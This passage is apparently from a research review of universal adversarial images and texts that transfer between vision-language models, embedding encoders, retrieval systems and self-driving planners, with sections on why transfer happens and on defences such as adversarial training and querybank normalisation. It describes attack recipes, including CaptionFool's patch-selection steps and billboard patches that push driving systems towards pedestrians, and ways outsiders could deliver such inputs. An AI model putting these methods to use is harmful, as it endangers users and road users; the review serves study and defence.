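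The highest success rates come from perturbations made for one picture. The 2025 paper that introduced M-Attack reports in its title a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 (cited in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, 2026). In a later comparison by *DarkLLM* (2026), M-Attack reached its target on 66% of pictures with GPT-4.1, 65% with GPT-4o, 53% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 42% with Gemini 3 Flash and 34% with GPT-5-mini.

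*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found a similar drop between generations of models from the same company. One attack succeeded 69% of the time on both GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4.1-mini, but 33% on GPT-5-nano and 47% on GPT-5-mini. This test was more lenient because the models only had to decide whether a picture and a text matched, and the attack altered both.

Open models also vary widely in how vulnerable they are to attack. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), targeted attacks succeeded more than 45% of the time on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at the larger perturbation budgets, but about 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision at any budget. An average over several models would hide this difference.

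*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that direct transfer was less effective on commercial models than on open ones, and attributes this to a larger difference between surrogate and victim. Its tests on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4 therefore used several surrogates and random changes to the image during optimisation.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports the most recent examples, in which altered pictures were submitted to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through their ordinary web pages. All three models described a panda as a dog, and described a pizza as if the picture showed elephants and their surroundings. Each perturbation was made for one picture. The examples were selected, so they don't give a success rate.

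### Forcing a word into a caption

An attacker with full access to the whole model can optimise for the final answer instead of the embedding. Parekh (2026), in *CaptionFool*, did this with BLIP, a captioning model whose encoder divides a picture into 576 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and represents it with 577 vectors, one for each patch and one for the picture as a whole. The attack changes only a few patches, in the same places and by the same amounts in every picture:

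1. Run BLIP on a batch of photographs and find the patches that receive the most attention, meaning those that most influence the model's other internal vectors.
2. Keep the positions that recur most often across the batch.
3. Adjust the pixels there until BLIP is likely to produce a caption containing the target word.

Parekh computed each perturbation from 20 photographs and tested it on 50 from a different collection. For eleven harmless words, such as "balloon" and "pillow", the average success rate was 52% with three patches, 84% with five and 94% with seven, which cover about 1.2% of the picture. For offensive words, the average with seven patches was 96%.

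An attack seems to count as a success if the target word appears in the caption, even if the attacker doesn't control the rest. One attacked caption still mentioned a person on a motorcycle and only added a bottle.

The result is strong evidence of universality across pictures for one model, but Parekh did not test transfer to others. Since the optimisation runs through BLIP's own language component, the experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues give some reason to expect poor transfer.

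### Driving systems

In driving, the output is the car's movement, so researchers can measure the consequences of a fooled encoder more directly. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) computes one faint perturbation per driving video and adds it to every frame. The attack caused average steering errors of 29.2°, 25.6° and 3.5° in three networks that turn camera images into steering and acceleration. The third network's error may be smaller because it also receives estimates of motion between frames, which the attack left unchanged.

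Zhang and colleagues had full access to each network. They optimised and tested each perturbation on the same 15 to 66 frames, so each is universal only across one short video. The videos were recordings, so a wrong steering angle could not change the frames that followed.

Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, attacked four planners that choose from a fixed list of possible routes. An encoder turns the camera images into a top-down representation of the scene, a scoring network rates every route, and the planner takes the one with the highest score. DiffusionDrive has 20 starting routes, while the other three planners, all versions of GTRS, have between 4,096 and 16,384.

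They compared an attack that only disturbs the encoder's output with one that pushes the planner towards dangerous routes. Both attacks made a separate perturbation for each scene, with a budget of 8/255 on the front camera. The table gives the percentage of simulated scenes that ended in a collision the car caused.

| Planner | No attack | Attack on the encoder | Attack on the route |
|---|---|---|---|
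| DiffusionDrive | 1.0 | 1.0 | 38.4 |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3 | 16.0 | 50.7 |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5 | 11.2 | 45.0 |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9 | 5.7 | 25.8 |

Disturbing the encoder had no real effect on the number of DiffusionDrive's collisions and even reduced GTRS-Dense's. An example with invented scores helps explain why. Suppose a planner gives a safe route a score of 2.0 and a dangerous one 1.4. Lowering both scores by 0.5 leaves the safe route ahead, but lowering the safe score by 0.35 and raising the dangerous one by 0.35 makes the planner switch, even though each score changes less.

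Bouzidi and colleagues express this as a bound. If a change of size d in the encoder's output can move any score by at most L · d, and the safe route leads by a margin m, they argue that the planner switches once

d > m / (2L).

Under their condition, a change must be at least this large to reverse the ranking. It must also move the scores in the right directions, which the encoder attack evidently often failed to do.

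In a smaller test, a single perturbation used on every frame also raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 0.9% to 34.7% and GTRS-DP's from 14.7% to 44.7%. A visible patch, pasted onto a vehicle ahead in the camera images, had a weaker effect. With one patch for each recorded drive, the collision rate rose from 1.3% to 13.6% for DiffusionDrive, but only from 9.3% to 10.7% for GTRS-DP.

Bouzidi and colleagues then computed a universal perturbation on each planner and tried it on the other three. They report almost no transfer between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS planners. The two designs differ in their encoders, the resolution at which they process images, and how they generate routes.

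A perturbation made for GTRS-DP transferred weakly to GTRS-Dense and GTRS-Aug, two planners in the same family that share its encoder. It lowered the driving score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.78 on GTRS-DP, 0.09 on GTRS-Dense and 0.03 on GTRS-Aug. The paper counts any drop in score as a successful attack, so both transfers have a success rate of 100%. By the same measure, a patch of random colours succeeded 42% to 55% of the time in the test across many drives. The collision rates in the transfer test are all multiples of 1/79, which suggests that it covered only 79 scenes.

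Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues found much stronger transfer between three driving systems built on vision-language models (*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, 2025). In the driving simulator CARLA, they placed visible patches on a bus shelter near a crossing and on a motorway billboard. They designed the patches to make the systems recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian or turning towards a barrier. The table gives success rates at the crossing, in percent, with surrogates in rows and victims in columns.

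| Patch made for | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
| OmniDrive | 61.7 | 84.4 | 68.5 |
| LeapVAD | 65.2 | 72.1 | 71.7 |

Patches succeed 77% of the time on average against their own system (the diagonal) and 65% against the others. Fernandez and colleagues report transfer rates of 73% to 91%, where the transfer rate is a patch's success on another system divided by its success on its own. By that definition, the LeapVAD patch's rate on OmniDrive should be 101% instead of the 85% they list, so their summary slightly understates the transfer. The effect also lasted, with transferred patches affecting 65% to 79% of frames, too many for a safeguard designed only for brief errors.

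Several differences could explain why transfer was strong here and almost absent between the planners. The three systems all use large, general-purpose image encoders, two of them CLIP-type, and Fernandez and colleagues trace 77% to 82% of the vulnerability to the encoder. Fernandez and colleagues also used large visible patches, which should survive a change of resolution better than a faint pattern. Neither study tests these causes separately, and Fernandez and colleagues ran only five simulated trips for each pair of patch and system.

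### When two checks share an encoder

Developers often add a second check in case the first one fails. An online marketplace might use one classifier to detect banned goods in photographs and another to detect misleading listings. If both classifiers use embeddings from the same encoder, a perturbation that corrupts those embeddings may get past both.

Suppose each check misses 10% of attacks. The probability that both miss the same attack is

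P(A misses and B misses) = P(A misses) · P(B misses, given that A misses).

If the checks fail independently, this is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the second factor is 1 and the result is 10%, so the second check adds nothing. Between these extremes, with p the miss rate of each check and ρ the correlation between their misses, the joint rate is

p² + ρ · p(1 − p).

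If the two checks' failures have a correlation of 0.5, an attack passes both with probability 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. Out of 10,000 attacks, 550 would then pass both checks, compared with 100 if the failures were independent and 1,000 if the checks fully shared a flaw.

Even the 10% may be too optimistic, because it is an average over many attacks. Someone who finds a universal perturbation that passes both checks can add it to every picture they submit, so the miss rate for that attacker could be close to 100%.

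The evidence that models with a shared encoder fail together depends on the attack. X-Transfer's perturbation corrupts embeddings and degraded every vision-language model tested, though by very different amounts even when two models had the same encoder. The images from Schaeffer and colleagues were tailored to whole models and did not transfer even between models with identical encoders. Simple classifiers and similarity scores that use the embedding directly are therefore probably most at risk of failing together. A language model between the encoder and the decision can make failures less alike but does not make them independent.

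Using different encoders should help, but sometimes only a little. Fernandez and colleagues combined the predictions of their three driving systems, and attacks still succeeded 58% to 64% of the time. This does not prove that the systems share a flaw, because a majority vote helps only when each system usually works. If three systems each failed independently 65% of the time, at least two would fail together 72% of the time, so the vote would fail more often than a single system.

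A developer can measure how often both checks miss the same attack, instead of assuming their misses are independent, by running the same attacks against both. If each check misses 10% of the attacks and 6% get past both, the correlation between their misses is (0.06 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.56. The test needs to include attacks computed on the shared encoder, because the checks' random errors could be nearly independent even if a deliberate attack tends to fool both.

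### Where outsiders can insert an image

Many systems process images that strangers supply. *LAMP* (2026) considers attackers who post pictures on social media or place advertisements on a web page that a model will process. These attackers cannot know which other images the model will receive, how many, or in what order. A universal perturbation suits this situation because it does not depend on the surrounding content. The paper's attack is designed to work when only a few of the images carry the perturbation.

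Attackers can also target public search collections, where one uploaded hub can appear in the results for many unrelated queries. For attacks on driving systems, Fernandez and colleagues suggest using printed posters or hacked digital displays in existing advertising spaces, where a strange pattern would attract less suspicion. The faint perturbations in the other driving studies are harder to deliver because the attacker has to alter the camera's signal before it reaches the driving system.

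There appears to be no documented real-world attack that used a universal image against a vision-language model or a driving system. The driving results come from simulators and recorded video, and researchers themselves submitted the altered pictures to the commercial models. An attack might go unnoticed, though, because a wrong caption caused by a perturbation can look like an ordinary mistake.

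## Why an input transfers, and when it does not

Researchers have proposed four explanations for why attacks transfer between models. Two models may share attack directions, rely on the same fragile patterns in the training data, or come to represent the world in similar ways, or one may inherit weights from the other. These explanations overlap, and more than one can apply to the same attack. Many of the experiments behind them used perturbations made for a single image, so the findings may not fully hold for universal inputs.

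### Overlapping attack directions

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, argued that every image is surrounded by a subspace of perturbations that fool a given model. An example transfers when it lies where the subspaces of two models overlap. If so, transfer should increase with the number of dimensions the models share, and an input pushed well past the surrogate's decision boundary will usually cross the victim's too.

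To count the dimensions, they looked for perpendicular perturbations that each raise the surrogate's loss enough to change the label. Suppose each must achieve at least a fraction α of the increase available along the gradient. The squared cosines between the gradient and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so the number of directions k satisfies

kα² ≤ 1, or k ≤ 1/α².

If the loss is roughly linear near the image and a fifth of its largest possible increase is enough, up to 25 perpendicular directions will work.

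On two simple networks that read handwritten digits, the method found an average of 44 directions that fooled the surrogate, 25 of which also fooled the victim. Random vectors from the space spanned by these directions fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the victim 89%. On two convolutional networks, the method found 15 directions that fooled the surrogate, and only about 2 of them also fooled the victim.

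The decision boundaries of different models also tended to lie close together. In one test, the surrogate's boundary was 1.64 away from the image on average, and the victim's differed from it by 0.63, even though the victim had been trained to resist attacks. A perturbation of length 5 is more than long enough to cross both.

The best evidence against a general rule comes from the same paper. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. They then altered two central pixels in every image, giving them opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. The product of the two pixels then predicted the label perfectly, but a linear classifier cannot compute a product. Both classifiers were still easy to fool, but perturbations that fooled one did not fool the other. The dataset is artificial,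 but the result proves that two accurate, vulnerable models need not share any attacks.

Overlap is also closer to a description of transfer than a cause, because it doesn't explain why two models' subspaces overlap. Another of their experiments suggests that the cause lies in the data. They took half the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, scaled it to length 4, and used it to shift every digit towards the other class. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% on a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 51% on a quadratic one, from 99.3% to 43% on a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% on a convolutional one. For this small problem, something close to a doubly universal perturbation can therefore be computed from the dataset alone, without using any model.

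### Fragile features learned from similar data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made the data the centre of their explanation. For a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. It is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0,

meaning that its sign tends to agree with the label. It is robust if this average stays positive even after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation for each image. Suppose a faint texture gives +0.2 on an average dog and −0.2 on an average cat, and the perturbation budget lets an attacker shift it by 0.5. The texture is useful, but the attacker can turn a dog's +0.2 into −0.3.

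Ordinary training teaches a network to use any feature that helps predict the correct label, whether or not people can see it. Even if their designs differ, two networks trained on similar data should therefore learn many of the same fragile features, and the same perturbations should cause errors in both. The perturbations should also contain real information about the classes that another network could learn.

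Ilyas and colleagues tested the second prediction with the relabelling method that Park and colleagues later applied to universal perturbations. They perturbed each training image towards a random class and labelled it as that class. A new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they replaced the random class with one fixed other class for each original class, so a network relying on visible shapes would get nearly every test image wrong. A network trained on this version still classified 43.7% of the test images correctly.

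To test transfer, the researchers trained five network designs on pictures perturbed to fool a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This is what the explanation predicts, though five designs is a small sample.

Several findings on universal inputs fit this explanation too. The single words that broke three natural language inference classifiers in 2019 were associated with particular labels in the classifiers' shared dataset. X-Transfer's perturbations looked like aerial photographs when its surrogate models had been adapted to such images. In experiments by Park and colleagues, a new network learned less from universal perturbations than from image-specific ones, and the universal perturbations also transferred less well.

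In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) show that fragile features cannot account for every adversarial example. For each network they attacked, they trained four more copies from different random starting points and measured how far an adversarial image moved the copies' average output, on a scale where 1 is the typical difference between real images of the two classes. With a perturbation budget of 1/255, about 64% of successful examples scored below 0.1, meaning the copies' average output hardly changed. The share was 40% at 3/255, 15% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Small perturbations often rely on a quirk of one trained network, while larger ones mostly change something that all the copies have learned.

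This measure treats an effect on the copies as the sign of a feature, so it cannot by itself show that features cause transfer. Two other tests rely less on that assumption. Crawford and colleagues repeated an experiment that Preetum Nakkiran devised in 2019, in which the attacker fools one network while keeping the copies' answers correct. A new network trained on these examples, relabelled as before, reached 11.3% accuracy on ordinary images, compared with 62.0% for one trained on normal adversarial examples. The non-transferable examples were also less stable. After small random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes, 86% of them returned to their original label, while 95% of normal ones kept the false label.

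These results weaken the claim that features explain all adversarial examples, but they strengthen the link between features and transfer. The "sea lion" perturbation from 2020 is harder to explain this way, because it changed many labels on other networks but seldom to "sea lion". If those networks had shared the feature it exploited, the false label should have transferred too. Shared features seem to explain targeted transfer well when it happens. Untargeted transfer may require less than a shared feature, since an attacker can make a network give a wrong answer without knowing how it recognises anything.

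### Convergence on similar representations

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that models' representations grow more alike as the models become more capable, even when they differ in design, data and the kind of input they process. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It is about representations in general, but it implies that adversarial inputs should transfer more easily between unrelated models as those models improve.

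The most striking support comes from translation between embedding spaces. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a translator on a million embeddings from each of two text encoders. The embeddings came from different texts, so the translator never saw one text in both spaces. Three requirements guided it:

- Its output had to be indistinguishable, to a second network, from real embeddings in the target space.
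- Translating a vector there and back had to return roughly the original.
- Texts that were similar before translation had to stay similar after it.

Embeddings translated between Granite and GTR, two encoders with different underlying architectures, had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 with the true embeddings, compared with −0.03 without translation. The true embedding was the closest of 8,192 candidates 99% of the time. The two encoders had evidently arranged ordinary texts in much the same pattern, though in different coordinates.

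Translation worked less well with CLIP. It ranked the right match first for 0% to 35% of texts when translating into CLIP's space, and for 0% to 72% when translating out of it. It also worked less well on unusual texts. On medical records, the accuracy of translation from Granite to another encoder, GTE, fell from 95% to 8%, although the average cosine similarity hardly changed. Hubs are even less like ordinary texts and images, and the main experiments did not include any.

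Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, provide the main evidence against broad convergence. They found that common similarity scores rise for reasons that have nothing to do with shared structure. Embeddings with more entries look more similar by chance, and so do deeper models when researchers compare every pair of layers and report only the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the items so that each embedding from one model was paired with an embedding of the wrong item from the other. If τ is the score that only the top 5% of shuffled comparisons exceed, and s the real score, the corrected score is

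(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

With invented numbers, a raw similarity of 0.40 sounds substantial, but if shuffled data often reach 0.35, the corrected score is only 0.08.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with their texts. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used global score, compares the overall pattern of similarities among items in two models. Its correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. A local score, which counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours two models share, kept a correlation of about 0.85. The models increasingly agreed on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the contrast between strong local and weak global agreement still needs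 interpreting.

The correction matters when using similarity to predict whether attacks will transfer. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* proposes that developers test a model against surrogates with high and low CKA similarity to it, with suggested thresholds of about 0.55 and 0.35, on the theory that similar models have overlapping attack subspaces. No experiments have tested the proposal yet. Since uncorrected CKA rises with the size of the embeddings, a fixed threshold could class two wide models as similar when they have little in common.

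Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 10,329 attack prompts on 20 open language models and measured the models' similarity by comparing their nearest neighbours among 10,000 harmless prompts. A prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another fairly well whenever the two were very similar, but only sometimes when they were dissimilar. Similarity therefore seems sufficient for transfer but not necessary. However, the 20 models came from only three families, so some of the most similar pairs are probably closely related.

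They also trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts. This made the two models' representations more similar, and attacks computed on the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated. This result is better evidence than a correlation, but imitation also makes the models' answers more alike, so the experiment cannot show that the more similar representations caused the better transfer.

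A text trigger might transfer because different models represent its meaning similarly. In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) studied triggers for GPT-2 on three subjects. In the model's final layer, the triggers lay closer to the kind of text they were meant to produce than to unrelated text. One of them worked unchanged on OPT-350M, a separately trained model. However, two triggers also lay close to texts arguing the opposite view, so they may encode a subject more than a position. The final layer also reflects what the model is about to write, so the closeness could be a result of the attack's success rather than its cause.

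### Reused weights, and attacks on internal representations

Developers often start from a public model and adapt it, so two products may contain nearly the same weights. If shared weights were the main cause of transfer, attacks should work well between related models and poorly between unrelated ones, however capable the models are. The hubs that Zhang and colleagues made for search engines closely fit this pattern. They worked when one of the surrogates shared its core visual encoder with the victim, and almost never otherwise.

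An incidental result from Jha and colleagues shows how much related encoders can have in common. E5, GTE and Stella all build on BERT, presumably from the same pretrained weights. Their embeddings of the same text, compared without translation, had average cosines of 0.38 to 0.68, and the right match ranked first at least 99% of the time. Embeddings from different encoders normally cannot be compared, so these three must have kept much of BERT's coordinate system.

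Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explained why shared coordinates matter for some attacks and not for others. They describe a network as a representation φ(x) followed by a weight vector w that reads out the answer:

f(x) = w · φ(x).

Suppose one network computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its representation of the input x and w is its vector of weights. A second network uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Q and its inverse cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any attack on the input transfers perfectly. An attack that adds a vector δ directly to the representation may not transfer, because it changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). If w and δ are both (1, 0) and Q is a 90-degree rotation, the first output changes by 1 and the second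 does not change.

For a random rotation in H dimensions, the second network's change is on average a fraction

√( 2 / (πH) )

of the first's, and is as likely to help the victim as to harm it. With 512 dimensions, the fraction is about 3.5%.

The proof has limited bearing on input attacks because it assumes that the two networks agree on every input, including adversarial ones. Real networks agree mostly on ordinary data, and a transfer test measures whether they also agree on an adversarial input.

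Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points. They computed universal perturbations for the images of one class, applied either to the pixels or to an internal layer. Pixel perturbations worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks that were not used to compute them. Internal-layer perturbations transferred much worse, though those of an early layer sometimes did better. The transfer of pixel perturbations is evidence against reused weights being the whole explanation, because the networks shared a design and a dataset but had learned their weights separately. Using more surrogate networks to compute the perturbations did not help, unlike in X-Transfer, probably because ten networks of the same design add little variety.

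In their language model experiments, they optimised 80 vectors, fed directly into a model in place of word embeddings, and tested them on other models with embeddings of the same size. The vectors rarely worked on independently developed models, but they often worked as well as on the source model when both models were among 13 versions of one Llama 3 model, fine-tuned on different data or for different lengths of time. Average cosine similarities between two models' representations of the same text were above 0.9 within this group and below 0.05 between independent models. Some independent pairs still scored as high as 0.99 on CKA, which measures how similar the overall arrangement of representations is, so a similar arrangement was not enough for transfer without the same coordinates.

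Gupta and colleagues use this distinction to explain why images optimised on whole vision-language models had failed to transfer. A suffix of ordinary text, optimised on two such models, had success rates from 0% to 100% on 14 others. They argue that an image acts more like a change to the internal representation, because it reaches the language model through a connector that is different in every model. When they skipped the connector and optimised the vectors it would have produced, the attack did transfer.

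The explanation fits those failures, but the line between the two kinds of attack depends on what counts as the model. The same altered photograph attacks the input of a CLIP encoder and, on this account, the representation of a language model behind it. Cui and colleagues and Lu and colleagues later made images that transferred between whole vision-language models, so a model-specific connector makes transfer harder but not impossible. Shared weights do not guarantee transfer either, since the images that Schaeffer and colleagues optimised failed to transfer even between models with the same encoder.

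### Do the high-scoring regions of different encoders coincide?

A hub's embedding has to lie close to the mean direction of the queries. Comparing this direction between two encoders is usually meaningless, because their coordinates differ. An image x_A optimised on encoder A therefore has to be passed through encoder B to check whether its embedding there, f_B(x_A), points towards m_B, the mean of the queries in B.

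Even with a way to translate between embedding spaces, an attacker would still have to find pixels that B maps to the right place, because the attacker submits an image, not a vector. Translation might turn the mean of A's query embeddings into an estimate of B's, but anyone with a sample of B's query embeddings can average them directly.

Reused weights should make hubs transfer between related models. Shared neighbourhoods should make natural hubs partly coincide, because these hubs depend only on which items are neighbours. This gives little reason to expect adversarial hubs to transfer, since they lie away from ordinary data. Shared features could help if encoders trained on web captions associate similar patterns with photographs in general. The hub texts that Deguchi and colleagues published contain photography words, which hints at this, but the rest of each text may suit only one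 encoder.

A table could answer the question directly. Each row would be a hub optimised on one encoder, each column an encoder that scores it, and all the encoders would use the same queries. Raw cosines are not comparable between columns, so each cell could contain

T = (c_AB − b_B) / (c_BB − b_B),

where c_AB is the cosine between A's hub and the mean direction in B, c_BB is the same for B's own hub, and b_B is the average for ordinary images. T is 0 for a hub that does no better in B than an ordinary image, and 1 for one that does as well as B's own.

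The table should give the share of queries for which each hub ranks first as well as T, next to the figures for random noise and for the strongest natural hub, because a hub with a moderate T may still rarely rank first. The published averages for ImageBind imply that an ordinary image has a cosine of about 0.03 with the mean direction of the captions, and an adversarial hub about 0.86. A hub from another encoder that reached 0.45 would therefore have a T of about 0.5. Its average cosine with the captions would be about 0.20, well below the 0.31 that photographs have with their own captions.

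The choice of encoders matters as much as the scoring. Encoders that share weights would need to be marked, because a high score between them is not evidence that inputs transfer between unrelated encoders. Making several hubs per encoder, each from a different starting image, would show whether a low score is due to the pair of encoders or to the starting image.

Several published experiments supply parts of such a table, and Zhang and colleagues came closest. As in the example, their transferred hubs moved towards the centre of unrelated victims' text embeddings but won almost no searches. But each test used three surrogates, so the results cannot show which pairs of encoders are compatible.

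The results in X-Transfer are more favourable to an attacker. Its targeted perturbations made nine unseen encoders prefer a chosen caption for most images, so one pattern can push images towards corresponding places in many embedding spaces. An attacker could target the mean of many captions instead of a single caption, though making images rank first in searches would still be harder than making the target outscore a list of labels.

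For text, Zhao and colleagues tried one fixed sentence on ten automatic judges, which fills a whole row in a table of inputs against models. But the judges were mostly language models, not encoders, so the result does not show whether embeddings coincide. Hub texts for encoders would be a cleaner test and would take little compute. Deguchi and colleagues have already found one for each of ten encoders, which fills the diagonal of a ten-by-ten table. Scoring each text with the other nine encoders would fill the remaining 90 cells without any new search.

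Low scores throughout the table would not rule out a single input that is a hub in both A and B. A hub made on A alone would not be expected to land near the mean in B, but an attacker could optimise one input on both encoders at once. The images that Schaeffer and colleagues optimised on eight vision-language models worked on all eight and on no others. If the same is true of hubs, the high-scoring regions of A and B share inputs that an attack on a single encoder is unlikely to find.

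## Defences and how they were tested

Many defences stop inputs that attackers made before the defence existed. An attacker who knows about a defence can search for new inputs that get past it, which researchers call an adaptive attack. Few defences against universal inputs have been tested this way, and those that have did worse than their headline figures suggest.

### Adversarial training

The oldest of these defences trains a model on attacks against itself. In the version that Mądry and colleagues studied in 2017, each training step first finds a harmful perturbation for every image in the batch, then updates the model's parameters θ to handle the perturbed images correctly:

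minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε of L( f(x + v), y ) ].

If the search for v takes ten gradient steps, each update costs about eleven times as much as in ordinary training.

These perturbations are image-specific, but a model that resists them also resists universal ones of the same size. For any model,

max over v of P( v fools x ) ≤ P( some v fools x ),

because an attacker who must use one v on every image cannot do better than one who may choose a new v each time. Suppose one perturbation fools only the first of two images and another fools only the second. The image-specific attacker succeeds on both images and the universal attacker on one.

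With CLIP, the difficulty is to harden the image encoder without losing its match with text. *TeCoA*, a method by Mao and colleagues, does this by keeping captions in the training loss, as *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) explains. For each perturbed image it minimises

−log( exp(cos(f(x + v), g(c_y))/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(f(x + v), g(cₖ))/τ) ),

where c_y is the caption for the correct class and the sum covers the captions for all classes. Its training data are ImageNet photographs, and the encoder tends to overfit to them.

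FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues introduced in *Robust CLIP* (2024), fine-tunes the image encoder without labels or captions. It minimises ‖f(x + v) − f₀(x)‖², where f₀ is a frozen copy of the original encoder, so a perturbed image should get the clean image's original embedding. Clean images keep roughly their old embeddings, which makes it easier to put the new encoder into an existing product. On a small CLIP transformer, FARE did worse than TeCoA on ImageNet and was slightly less robust, but it performed nearly as well as the original CLIP on clean images from other collections.

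Even a hardened encoder makes many mistakes under attack. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested TeCoA with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, at a budget of only 1/255. Accuracy averaged 26.6% over 16 datasets and ranged from 1.3% to 66.1%. The paper's own method is designed to keep the encoder's attention on the same parts of an image during an attack. In its main test, accuracy was 23.8 points higher than FARE's under attack but 3.4 points lower on clean images.

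AutoAttack computes its perturbations on the hardened model itself, so these encoders were tested against an attacker who knows about the defence. But the perturbation limit was a sixteenth of the one used for adversarial hubs, and master images that start from random pixels have no such limit.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Later methods mostly try to gain robustness while losing less ordinary accuracy. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) guides training with better descriptions than bare class names. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) argues that training on a classification dataset limits how well robustness carries over to new tasks, because it differs too much from CLIP's original training. Its method, AdvFLYP, instead trains on web images with their captions and keeps both embeddings and predictions close to those of the original model. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot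 Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (October 2026) also limits how far image embeddings may drift, but uses the original text encoder's responses to set a separate limit for each image.

All of these methods harden the image encoder. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) also hardened the text encoder and tested it on news items with a few altered characters. With four or more alterations, the accuracy of ordinary CLIP and of FARE fell almost to zero. The new text encoder did best at every number of alterations, although its training used only one alteration, and it reduced performance on images very little. Only models with both encoders hardened resisted attacks on both images and text. These results are weak evidence about hub texts, because an attacker can choose every token of a hub text and does not have to stay close to an existing sentence.

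*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) presents a defence that requires no training. It relies on attacked images being "falsely stable", meaning that small further changes move their embeddings unusually little. The defence adds its own perturbation to push the embedding away from where the attacker left it. On 16 datasets, it worked better than earlier test-time defences adapted to CLIP, with no noticeable loss on clean images. It also further improved adversarially trained encoders. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026), an overview, calls defences that leave a model's parameters unchanged "training-free", but this one still needs extra computation for each image. An adaptive attacker would look for a perturbation that survives the defence, rather than one that maximises classification error.

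### Hardened encoders against other kinds of perturbation

Huang and colleagues tested X-Transfer on FARE and TeCoA encoders trained on perturbations of up to 2/255. The table gives relative success rates in percent, averaged over eight classification datasets. In the column for ordinary encoders, the perturbations come from the pool of 64.

| Perturbation | Nine ordinary encoders | FARE | TeCoA |
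|---|---|---|---|
| At most 12/255 per colour value | 75.6 | 13.4 | 6.6 |
| Penalty on overall size | 89.7 | 58.3 | 27.0 |
| Visible patch | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.8 |

Adversarial training worked well against the kind of perturbation used in training, even at six times the size, but gave no protection against patches. The result in the middle row is partly due to larger perturbations, because Huang and colleagues set no fixed limit on their size. They only penalised overall size, and they reduced the penalty as the pool grew.

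The low success rates in the top row come from attacks that weren't adapted to the defence. None of the surrogate pools contained a hardened encoder. Adding a few would probably raise the success rates, although the patches succeeded without them.

Zhang and colleagues did not test their adversarial hubs on hardened encoders. They doubt that adversarial training suits search, partly because it is hard to apply to large models and a search encoder has to notice small differences between ordinary images. It is also hard to specify during training which images and texts should not be close.

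### Querybank normalisation

In 2022, Bogolin, Croitoru and colleagues, in *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation*, proposed correcting for natural hubs without retraining the encoder. The operator collects a bank of typical queries b₁ to b_N and measures how close each item in the collection is to all of them. When a user types a query q, item j gets the score

exp( β · cos(q, gⱼ) ) / Σᵢ exp( β · cos(bᵢ, gⱼ) ),

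where gⱼ is the item's embedding and β controls the strength of the correction. An item that is close to every query in the bank has a large denominator, which lowers its score. The invented example below uses three bank queries and β = 20, the value that worked best in their tests.

| Item | Cosine with the user's query | Cosine with each bank query | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right photograph | 0.31 | 0.05 | 60 |
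| Universal hub | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Hub for this subject only | 0.60 | 0.05 | 20,000 |

The correction ranks the universal hub last. It has no effect on the narrower hub, because none of the bank queries is about that hub's subject.

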